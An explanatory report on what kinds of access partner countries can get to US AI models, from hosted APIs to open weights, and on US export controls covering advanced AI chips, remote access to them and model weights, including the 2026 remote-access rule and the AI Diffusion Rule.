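# Model weights or hosted access: what partner countries can obtain from US AI providers

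## What kinds of access to an AI model are there, and what does each allow?

A small number of firms in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Everyone else gets them from those firms as an app, a service that local software calls over the internet, a file to download, or a machine in a government data centre. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier systems (the largest and most capable at present) at about 90 per cent.

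A partner country, meaning one that the United States treats as an ally or as an acceptable customer for its AI technology, depends on American companies and the American government to a degree that varies with the kind of access it has obtained. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to disable its two most advanced models for every customer worldwide. Customers who used those models over the internet lost access, but nobody could have disabled model weights already stored on a ministry's own servers in the same way.

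### Weights, inference and chips

A model's weights are stored in a file. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern AI model as layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and most of what that money buys is in the weights file, which anyone with access to it can copy.

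Inference is the use of the finished model. Software turns the user's text into numbers, and the chips multiply those numbers by the weights, layer after layer, to produce a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The weights don't change during this process. A page-long answer takes hundreds of these passes, and newer "reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need many more.

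Weights are of little use without chips to run them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced a model named Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. No single AI chip holds that much in its fast memory, so answering even one question requires a group of linked chips, and serving a ministry with thousands of staff requires more. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that, even for much smaller models, permission to download a model does not amount to the ability to run it.

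*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that countries without such chips can partly get around the shortage by downloading smaller versions of models that run on conventional servers. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The shortage of chips therefore prevents countries from running the newest and largest models, but it restricts them much less in running models as good as those of a few years ago.

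A model is also only one part of a product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests. Anyone who receives only the weights has to build the other parts.

### Six forms of access

Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access from models that only the developer can access to models whose weights, code and training data are all public. Their scale leaves out two options that a government has, a sealed deployment and the means to train its own model. Including these, there are six forms worth comparing.

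The most limited kind of access is a finished application, such as a chat window or a translation tool. An API (application programming interface) allows more, because the customer's own software can send requests to the model and receive answers, so a hospital or ministry can build the model into its existing systems. Both are hosted access, meaning the model runs on servers that the provider controls. The customer can query the model but ordinarily cannot alter it, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes, and the provider can track who uses it and limit how much they use it.

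Some providers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data to change how it behaves. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a customised version on its own machines, and the customer uses that version through the API without receiving its weights. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) compares this with fine-tuning a downloaded model. The provider supplies the computing power and training code, which makes the work easy, but it can screen the training data and may stop supporting the version the customer built on. Fine-tuning a downloaded model is harder but generally more powerful.

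A sealed deployment puts a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not publish, on hardware in the customer's country or building. The customer's data can stay there, and technical and contractual barriers keep the customer from copying the weights.

A full copy of the weights usually means an open-weight model, which anyone can download subject to its licence. Bengio and colleagues stress that such a release is irreversible. This protects users because the developer cannot take the model back, but the developer also cannot push out a repair when somebody finds a flaw. Developers of open-weight models mostly keep their training data and training code private, so a government can examine the weights without knowing what data the model was trained on.

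The deepest form of access is having the chips, data and skilled people to train a model at home. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this out of reach at the frontier for all but a handful of states, because the cost of keeping up with the leaders multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. They think control over inference, deployment and data is a realistic aim. Smaller national models are more attainable, and several governments are funding them.

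| Form of access | Who can switch it off | Who sees the data | Who can inspect or change the model | Who chooses the version | What the user could leak or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished application | The provider, at once | The provider, within its contract | The provider | The provider | Documents that staff paste in; harmful requests that slip past the filters |
| API | The provider or its cloud host, at once | The provider and possibly the host, within their contracts | The provider; the user only writes instructions | The user, from the provider's current menu | The same, plus answers in bulk that could train a rival model |
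| Fine-tuning through the provider | The provider or its cloud host, at once | The same parties, who also hold the training examples | The user changes behaviour within set limits and cannot inspect the weights | The provider, which can retire the underlying model | The training examples; a version with weaker safeguards |
| Sealed deployment | The provider, at once or only by ending updates, depending on the design | The customer, if the machine has no outside connection | Mostly the provider | The provider issues versions; the contract settles who installs them | The closed weights themselves, if the barriers fail |
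| Full copy of the weights | No outsider, if the holder owns the chips | The holder | The holder | The holder, from whatever developers have released | A copy without safeguards; the weights, if they were not already public |
| Training a model of one's own | No outsider, though chip suppliers can block expansion | The owner | The owner | The owner | The weights, the training data and the methods |

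A country can improve its position in one column of the table and gain nothing in another, which is easy to miss when a provider advertises a service as "sovereign". IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) recommended to the Commerce Department that export packages offer data centres inside the partner's territory and confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data during processing. Both address who sees the data and which country's law applies to it, but the provider can still switch the service off. IFP counts that ability among the advantages of cloud services that US companies operate. For countries that are not close allies, it argues, the provider can check who its customers are, keep records of how they use the computing power and revoke access, whereas selling chips means giving up visibility and control. These security benefits for Washington are disadvantages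 for the customer in the table's first two columns.

The last column explains much of the providers' caution. Even API access lets others copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on a stronger model's answers. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Someone who steals the weights gets the original model rather than an imitation, and can then remove its safeguards. Each sealed deployment abroad adds another site to defend against such theft. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed, but Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

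### A defence ministry with classified documents

Suppose a defence ministry wants to translate and summarise classified documents. Neither task is exotic, and any leading model does both.

A finished application is unsuitable for classified documents because each one would travel to the provider's servers. An API has the same problem, though it could serve for press reports and other unclassified material. Fine-tuning through the provider would expose even more, since the most useful training examples would be past translations of classified texts, and the ministry would have to hand those over too. Yet the ministry may well want fine-tuning, because it works in Estonian, with its own abbreviations and unit names, and Bengio and colleagues note that models tend to perform less well in languages other than English.

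A sealed deployment keeps the ministry's documents in its own hands if the machine has no outside connection. The ministry gets a model close to the best available, but it cannot inspect the model, can adapt it only as far as the contract permits, and relies on the vendor for each new version. If relations worsen, an isolated machine might keep working for a while, though its model would gradually become outdated.

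With a full copy of an open-weight model, the ministry can train on its classified archive and keep the result indefinitely, but it must itself buy the chips, hire the staff, test the output and secure the system. The model will also be somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. That gap is probably tolerable for translation and summaries, but it might not be for a ministry that wants to find flaws in its own networks, a task at which the newest models are markedly better.

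*Foreign Ministry introduces secure AI system for classified government data* (Helsinki Times, 2026) reports that Finland's foreign ministry began piloting an assistant named UMAI on 13 October 2026. It runs in a secure environment approved for level IV material, the lowest of Finland's classification levels, and only a limited group of staff can use it so far. India has chosen the deepest form of access. *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (Hindustan Times) reports that the Bengaluru company Sarvam signed a five-year agreement in October 2026 to build AI applications for the army, navy and air force on its own models, including Sarvam 105B, and to run them on sovereign infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first awards under a £180 million programme for domestic AI companies on 2 December 2026.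 They include a contract for Arondite to help the Ministry of Defence integrate "open, secure and modular AI", which gives Britain control over how AI systems fit together but does not provide a British frontier model.

### The vocabulary of export control

American law applies mainly through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on commercial technology. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. An export licence is a government document that permits one specific transaction. Only a relatively small percentage of US exports need one, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*.

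BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* first defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code (human-readable program text, as opposed to the object code that machines run) to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats that release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an American laboratory shows controlled technology to a visiting Japanese engineer in California, this counts as exporting it to Japan. BIS's *Deemed exports* exempts permanent residents of the United States and naturalised citizens. The same guidance applies the idea abroad. Before a firm in a friendly country passes controlled US technology to an employee from a third country, it must obtain any licence that a transfer to that third country would require.

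Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The State Department decides which countries are on it. Its changes take effect for D:5 even before BIS updates the list in the EAR, according to *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick. For example, the State Department lifted Cambodia's designation in November 2025, and BIS (2026) amended the EAR to match, effective 3 February 2026.

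### Who can refuse

The US government, the developer of a US model, and the cloud company that hosts it can each deny a foreign customer access to the model.

The government did so on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for Americans as well. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

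Developers can refuse access without a government order. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building fully open AI search tools, notes that an outside provider can change its prices, terms of service and permitted uses, or end access altogether. Most such changes are ordinary business decisions, but they can be nearly as disruptive as a ban for a customer whose working system is built on one version of one model.

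Buyers most easily overlook the cloud company, since it may have had no part in making the model. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had cut off certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained that the company had been investigating press reports of mass surveillance of civilians, which its standard terms prohibit. He said Microsoft found evidence supporting parts of the reporting in its own business records, including accounts and internal messages, without opening the ministry's files. Microsoft could cut off the storage even though some of it was in the Netherlands.

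Encryption would not have helped the Israeli unit, and neither would an open-weight model run on the same rented servers. If a country has a full copy of the weights, the developer can no longer refuse it access, but a cloud company still can. To run the model without a cloud company, the country needs its own chips, and for the most advanced ones it generally depends on American suppliers and the US government.

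## Which countries can obtain advanced US AI chips?

A country that wants to run a model on its own hardware must be able to buy that hardware. Suppliers can ship the most advanced American AI chips to Britain or Japan without a licence, so US export law is rarely an obstacle there. A Malaysian company generally needs a licence and cannot be sure of getting one. Buyers in China also need a licence, which BIS normally refuses.

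BIS published the current rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 19 November 2026. It determines which destinations need a licence and is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in third countries when they are not allowed to buy them. It also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for chips worldwide, although BIS never enforced it.

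BIS issued the remote access rule as an "interim final" rule, which lets the Commerce Department bypass much of the normal rulemaking process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect on the day of publication, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

### Destinations and owners

The controls cover AI chips above certain performance levels, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. They can also apply to chips made outside the United States, because BIS kept its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology. A chip subject to US jurisdiction remains so even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into its own server.

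BIS looks at where the chips are going and where the recipient's ultimate parent company is headquartered. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under arms embargoes. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain more trusted destinations. The table below draws on A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) for most of the review policies.

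| Destination or recipient | Is a licence needed? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Countries outside D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from those named below | No | Not applicable |
| Countries in D:1 or D:4 | Yes, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6 | Presumes approval |
| United Arab Emirates | No for approved recipients, yes for others | Presumes approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | Case by case |
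| Macau and D:5 countries, and companies headquartered there, wherever they operate | Yes | Presumes denial, except for some less powerful chips, which it reviews case by case |

A presumption of approval still leaves the buyer waiting for a foreign government's decision, but the buyer can plan on the likely answer.

Whether a buyer needs a licence depends on its ownership as well as its location, so some buyers in licence-free countries still need one. A German company in Frankfurt can buy advanced chips without a licence, but the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Shanghai company falls in the table's last row. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, this restriction predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS kept it in force even while declining to enforce that rule.

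China can obtain some chips. BIS's January 2026 notice in the Federal Register set a limit of 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of a chip's computing power, and a further limit on how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory. Nvidia's H200 is below the TPP limit at 15,832, while its newer Blackwell B200 is above it at about 36,000. Washington has allowed limited H200 shipments to China under licence, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its AI chips from abroad* (2026).

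### Five countries that now need licences

BIS singled out the five newly restricted countries for "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with Chinese buyers. None of the five is under a US arms embargo. According to a commentary on the rule in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced US chips after Washington tightened its controls on China. Data centres in the region rented computing power to Chinese customers, and according to the commentary, some of the chips probably went on to China as well.

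The Tech Portal reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to China, which the company denies. Earlier press reports had also named Norway and South Africa, but neither is on the final list.

BIS reviews applications for the five countries with no presumption of approval or denial. It weighs the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, so a Thai company's chances depend partly on the Thai government's conduct. Most of the EAR's licence exceptions, which let exporters ship without applying for a licence, are unavailable.

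Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, do not need the licence. In return, their suppliers must report the shipments to BIS each month. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) lists the contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and export classification
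- its TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

Each report is due by the first business day of the following month. An American cloud company can therefore install the newest chips in a data centre outside Jakarta and have its supplier file the report afterwards, while an Indonesian company building in the same area has to wait for BIS to decide.

This exception pushes the five countries towards American-run data centres. A Malaysian ministry that wants to run an open-weight model on its own chips may find it much quicker to rent capacity from an American company in Malaysia. The company could then end the service, as Microsoft did with the Israeli defence unit. Washington would also keep the oversight that IFP valued in American-run cloud services.

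The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce also intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible penalties include import restrictions, new licence rules and additions to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. Malaysia had already begun to tighten its own oversight. In the week before the rule, its trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

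Countries cannot easily avoid the licence by designing their own chips. Chip designers commonly hire a separate manufacturer, called a foundry, to make their chips. BIS presumes that certain chips made with the most advanced processes are controlled data centre chips unless the foundry can show otherwise. The November rule removes some ways of doing so when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in one of the five countries or in D:1, D:4 or D:5. Such a designer generally needs approved or authorised status. A Brazilian start-up that designs an AI chip might therefore have to satisfy BIS before an advanced foundry abroad would make the chip.

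### Renting the chips instead of buying them

US rules stopped Chinese companies from buying Blackwell chips, but the companies had been able to rent time on chips owned by data centres in Southeast Asia. They sent their programs and data over the internet and received the results, so the chips never entered China. According to The Tech Portal, Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure overseas capacity before a rule arrived.

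New section 744.24 of the EAR requires a supplier to get a licence before sending covered chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent is headquartered there. The requirement applies to data centres in any foreign country, including countries that need no licence for their own purchases. The text does not cover data centres in the United States, since chips installed there have not left the country.

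When a chip runs a model, it mostly multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each result to a running total. Each multiplication and the addition that follows make up one multiply-accumulate operation. TPP is the maximum number of these operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by two (because each contains a multiplication and an addition) and then by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

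For Nvidia's H100, a data centre chip of the generation before Blackwell, the calculation with 8-bit numbers is:

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from getting a higher score just because it uses shorter numbers. The H100 does half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in question. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to cross the threshold of 12,000,000. Fewer of the newer chips are needed. According to the National Law Review commentary, 334 B200s are enough, as are four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each.

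That is a small installation by industry standards. Frontier training runs use many times more chips, so the control also covers companies that only want to fine-tune a model or serve one to their customers. Even the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice as much, 26,900,000 TPP a year, without a licence. The low figure does make evasion harder, because a Chinese developer would have to spread a large training run over many unconnected sites.

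The sum covers only the computing power that these companies receive. Suppose a Dutch operator rents 500 H100s in Rotterdam to the European subsidiary of a Shanghai company. That comes to 7,916,000 TPP, and the operator could have 20,000 more chips serving Dutch hospitals without affecting the total. The same customer then rents another 300 H100s at the operator's site in Antwerp. If the two sites are "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if only through a digital connection, BIS adds them together for a total of 12,665,600 TPP. The operator would need a licence for the arrangement, and so would a supplier that knew about it and wanted to send more chips to those sites.

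The control also covers indirect access, so it would still apply if the Shanghai company put a Dutch firm between itself and the operator. It covers a customer with no Chinese owner if that customer trains or supplies models for an end user in a D:5 country.

The obligation also continues after delivery. If the operator bought its chips for Dutch hospitals and later switches 800 of them to the Shanghai customer, BIS treats the switch as a "transfer (in-country)". The operator needs permission for this, even if it didn't import the chips itself. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients about this requirement. BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, a notice that a particular export needs a licence even where no general rule requires one.

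Operators that served such customers before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence. Operators that miss this deadline "face future export restrictions". The deadline applies to operators that provide "significant" computing power, but BIS does not define "significant". A&O Shearman thinks it is reasonable to expect that it includes anything above 12,000,000 TPP.

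BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions unless it provides otherwise. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that American operators get no exemption, unlike under the five-country requirement. The control excludes computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the supplier files information with BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent a large number of chips in Singapore to decide which shoes to show its customers, but it would lose the exclusion if the same chips also ran its chatbot.

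### What an operator must find out about its customers

A data centre company in Finland or Portugal can usually buy advanced US AI chips without a licence. It still has to know a good deal about who uses them. It can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) includes awareness that something is highly probable.

The operator must find out whether persons located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country own or control each customer, directly or indirectly. The customer's name may not show this, since a company registered in Ireland can belong to a Singapore holding company that belongs to a group in Hangzhou. BIS wants operators to trace ownership this far so that Chinese companies can't escape the control through restructurings or spin-offs. The operator must also know how much capacity such customers receive across all its linked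 sites, and whether other customers are training or supplying models for someone in a D:5 country.

The data centre must then be prepared to tell its chip supplier how it checks its customers, because BIS expects the supplier to obtain this information and be able to produce it. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead with the sale. Many suppliers would presumably rather lose the sale than take that risk.

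The check is trivial for a university or a hospital, but harder for a start-up with a dozen investment funds among its owners or a cloud company whose customers resell capacity. An operator that advertises a "sovereign" European cloud may dislike telling an American supplier how it vets its clients, because the supplier may pass the information to the US government, but this condition applies even if Europeans own the building and the chips.

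BIS can make it difficult for an operator to buy more chips, but the rule gives it no means of remotely switching off the ones the operator already has. Limiting purchases is still a serious threat because an operator that wants to offer the newest models needs new chips every few years, though the effect is slower than losing access to an API.

### BIS's disputed authority over rented computing power

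For years, BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity sends the user no goods, software or technology. It also did not treat a foreigner's remote use of software on American servers as an export, provided that the user could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

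BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have expanded the government's statutory power to restrict foreign adversaries' use of chips through cloud services. The bill won some support in both parties but has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new statute, which makes it awkward for BIS to claim the same power without one.

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", and it still formally regulates chips. Export law already lets BIS refuse a shipment because of what the recipient will do with it. In BIS's view, supplying chips to a data centre that serves mainly Chinese customers is like supplying machine tools to a missile factory.

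The comparison works well for new shipments but less well for chips already in place. BIS says a transfer occurs when an operator rents its existing chips to a different customer, even though nobody sells or moves a chip. Much of the legal dispute is about whether a change in who receives a chip's output can count as a transfer of the chip. If it can't, BIS is regulating a service that foreign companies provide outside the United States, which is the power the bill would have granted. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

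Since 2023, the EAR have restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this restriction always covered data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the total computing power. It invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. The National Law Review commentary ridicules the idea that the ban had always existed without the industry noticing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". An operator in Johor that relied on the old advice must now decide whether to report conduct it had good reason to think was legal.

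In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split within the government. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Nvidia had lobbied against restrictions on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States.

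Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Until BIS or a court changes the requirements, most operators have a practical reason to comply whatever they think of the law, because even an operator that wins the argument about its existing chips might find that no supplier will sell it more.

### Chips for the Gulf states

In July 2026, BIS gave the United Arab Emirates a privileged position by moving it out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the change by citing the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for US military operations and its commitment to prevent diversion. Commerce also approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips and servers without a licence.

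This approval covers only named recipients, not the whole country. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), an exporter must check that the consignee and every end user are listed in the EAR for the specific permission it wants to use. Companies in the UAE, including subsidiaries of American companies, can ask to be listed. Exporters must still screen for prohibited uses, and section 744.24 applies in the UAE as it does in the Netherlands.

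The UAE has also reaffirmed the investment commitments in its May 2025 AI framework with the United States, including matching investments in American AI infrastructure. A draft Commerce rule would have applied a similar requirement to foreign buyers more widely, making them invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home. Commerce withdrew the rule in March 2026, and a US official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early draft, according to *US abandons controversial AI chip rule demanding foreign investment* (2026).

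BIS's July announcement does not give the number of chips approved or delivered. Skadden refers only to "potentially significant quantities" of additional exports, a phrase that covers other goods as well as chips.

The July change did not apply to Saudi Arabia, which has long been in D:4. Its buyers therefore depend on licences, though the November rule gives D:4 countries a presumption of approval. By March 2026, Commerce had granted licences to Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip company, to supply AI hardware there. A Saudi company that wants more chips than its supplier's licence covers has to wait for another BIS decision, whereas an approved Emirati company can order more without one.

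## Does US law restrict sending model weights abroad?

An American developer can generally send the weights of a closed model to a customer in Warsaw without applying for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses chips according to their destination and who owns the recipient, but it has no such rule for models. This has been settled only since 19 November 2026. For the previous 22 months, the Export Administration Regulations required a licence to send the weights of the most capable closed models to any country, though BIS never enforced the requirement.

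### Why BIS put weights on the control list

US controls on AI began with hardware. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI. But a government that couldn't buy the chips might still obtain a finished model, and BIS had no control aimed at model weights until the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office.

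In the rule's preamble, BIS explained that weights are valuable because the rest of a model is often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. It also considered weights more vulnerable than chips, because smugglers have to move chips physically, while someone who steals weights can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. BIS saw some risk of theft even when a vetted company in an allied country with good export controls held the weights.

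BIS accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and that foreign companies might find uses that American ones would miss. It therefore regulated who could hold the weights and how securely, instead of keeping them all in the US, and it placed no new restrictions on applications or APIs. This rule didn't stop a foreign ministry from using the best American models over the internet, even if BIS would never let it have a copy of the weights.

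### What classification 4E091 covered

BIS created entry 4E091 for model weights in the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalogue of controlled items. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the entry covered the parameters of closed models whose training took 10^26 or more operations. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

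The threshold is 10^26 operations. An H100 can do about 990 trillion additions and multiplications per second with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 20,000 H100s would need 58 days to reach the threshold. Real training runs are considerably slower than this theoretical maximum, so only companies with very large clusters could produce a covered model.

The entry also covered models from other countries. If a French company had trained a model of this size in France on controlled American chips, the weights would have been under US jurisdiction, as would the weights of a fine-tuned or compressed version made later by another company.

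Open-weight models were exempt regardless of size. BIS described this as its general practice, and the rule's security guidelines stated that nothing in them should prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

BIS also exempted a closed model if training it took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. For example, if matching the best open-weight model took 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would be exempt, even though it was above the original threshold. A developer that was unsure could ask BIS to confirm the classification.

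This exemption kept BIS from restricting what foreigners could already download, but it had odd effects. Any published model counted, so a Chinese developer could have loosened the control on American companies by releasing a strong one. The exemption also depended on the number of training operations instead of ability, so an unusually efficient laboratory might have built a closed model that was better than every open one and still exempt.

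### One model in London and Warsaw

Suppose a Californian developer wants to put a copy of its closed model, trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, in a London data centre owned by a British company, and no exemption applies.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists 18 favoured destinations besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Macau and the countries in group D:5 formed the bottom tier, and all other countries formed the middle tier.

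Britain was also subject to the licence requirement, but a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let the developer send the weights without applying for one, because the company receiving them had its headquarters in a favoured country. The exception required the London facility to meet American security standards.

Those standards required the data centre to meet the US government's requirements for cloud services that hold its sensitive data, and a US-accredited assessor had to attest to this every year. The server area could have no windows. The operator needed guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. It also had to vet staff with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a D:5 country.

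Other conditions protected the file itself. The operator had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and to measure and limit how fast data could leave through each connection to them. If the limit was high enough for somebody to extract the whole file within six months, the connection had to be a narrow API, for example one that only returned the model's answers. For a 2.8-terabyte file like Kimi K3's, that threshold is about 180 kilobytes per second. One user reading answers needs far less than this, but a busy service for thousands of users could easily exceed it.

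To put a second copy in Warsaw, the developer would have needed a licence if a Polish company or ministry was going to hold the weights, and BIS would have presumed denial. Poland was in the middle tier, as were Portugal and Estonia, even though all three are NATO members. BIS set no quota for weights, whereas for chips it allowed each middle-tier country 790,000,000 TPP through 2027 (about 50,000 H100s) and presumed approval within that limit.

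The developer could still have placed the model in a Warsaw data centre owned by an American or British company. The licence exception covered companies from favoured countries wherever they operated, except in Macau and D:5 countries, if the data centre met the same security standards. The Polish ministry could then have used the model through an API. A data centre with advance approval from BIS could also have fine-tuned the model there, using up to 25 per cent as many operations as the original training.

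So whether BIS would object to sending the same file to the same city depended on the nationality of the company that held it. Poland would have had a frontier model within its borders but no control over it. Britain's position was better, though a British operator would have had to let American-accredited assessors inspect its building to keep its copy.

### Eighteen months on the books without enforcement

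Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling its policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS issued several guidance documents at the same time, including a policy statement on chips used to train AI models.

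Many people thought this ended the rule, as Akin Gump's title suggests. But an agency can't repeal a regulation with a press release, and Commerce inconsistently described the rescission as "announced" in the web version of its release and "initiated" in the PDF.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress can then reject it.

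In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May 2026, GAO agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule was not final, because the department had not completed the steps needed to repeal a regulation. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore remained law. But GAO also found that the decision not to enforce it was a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress.

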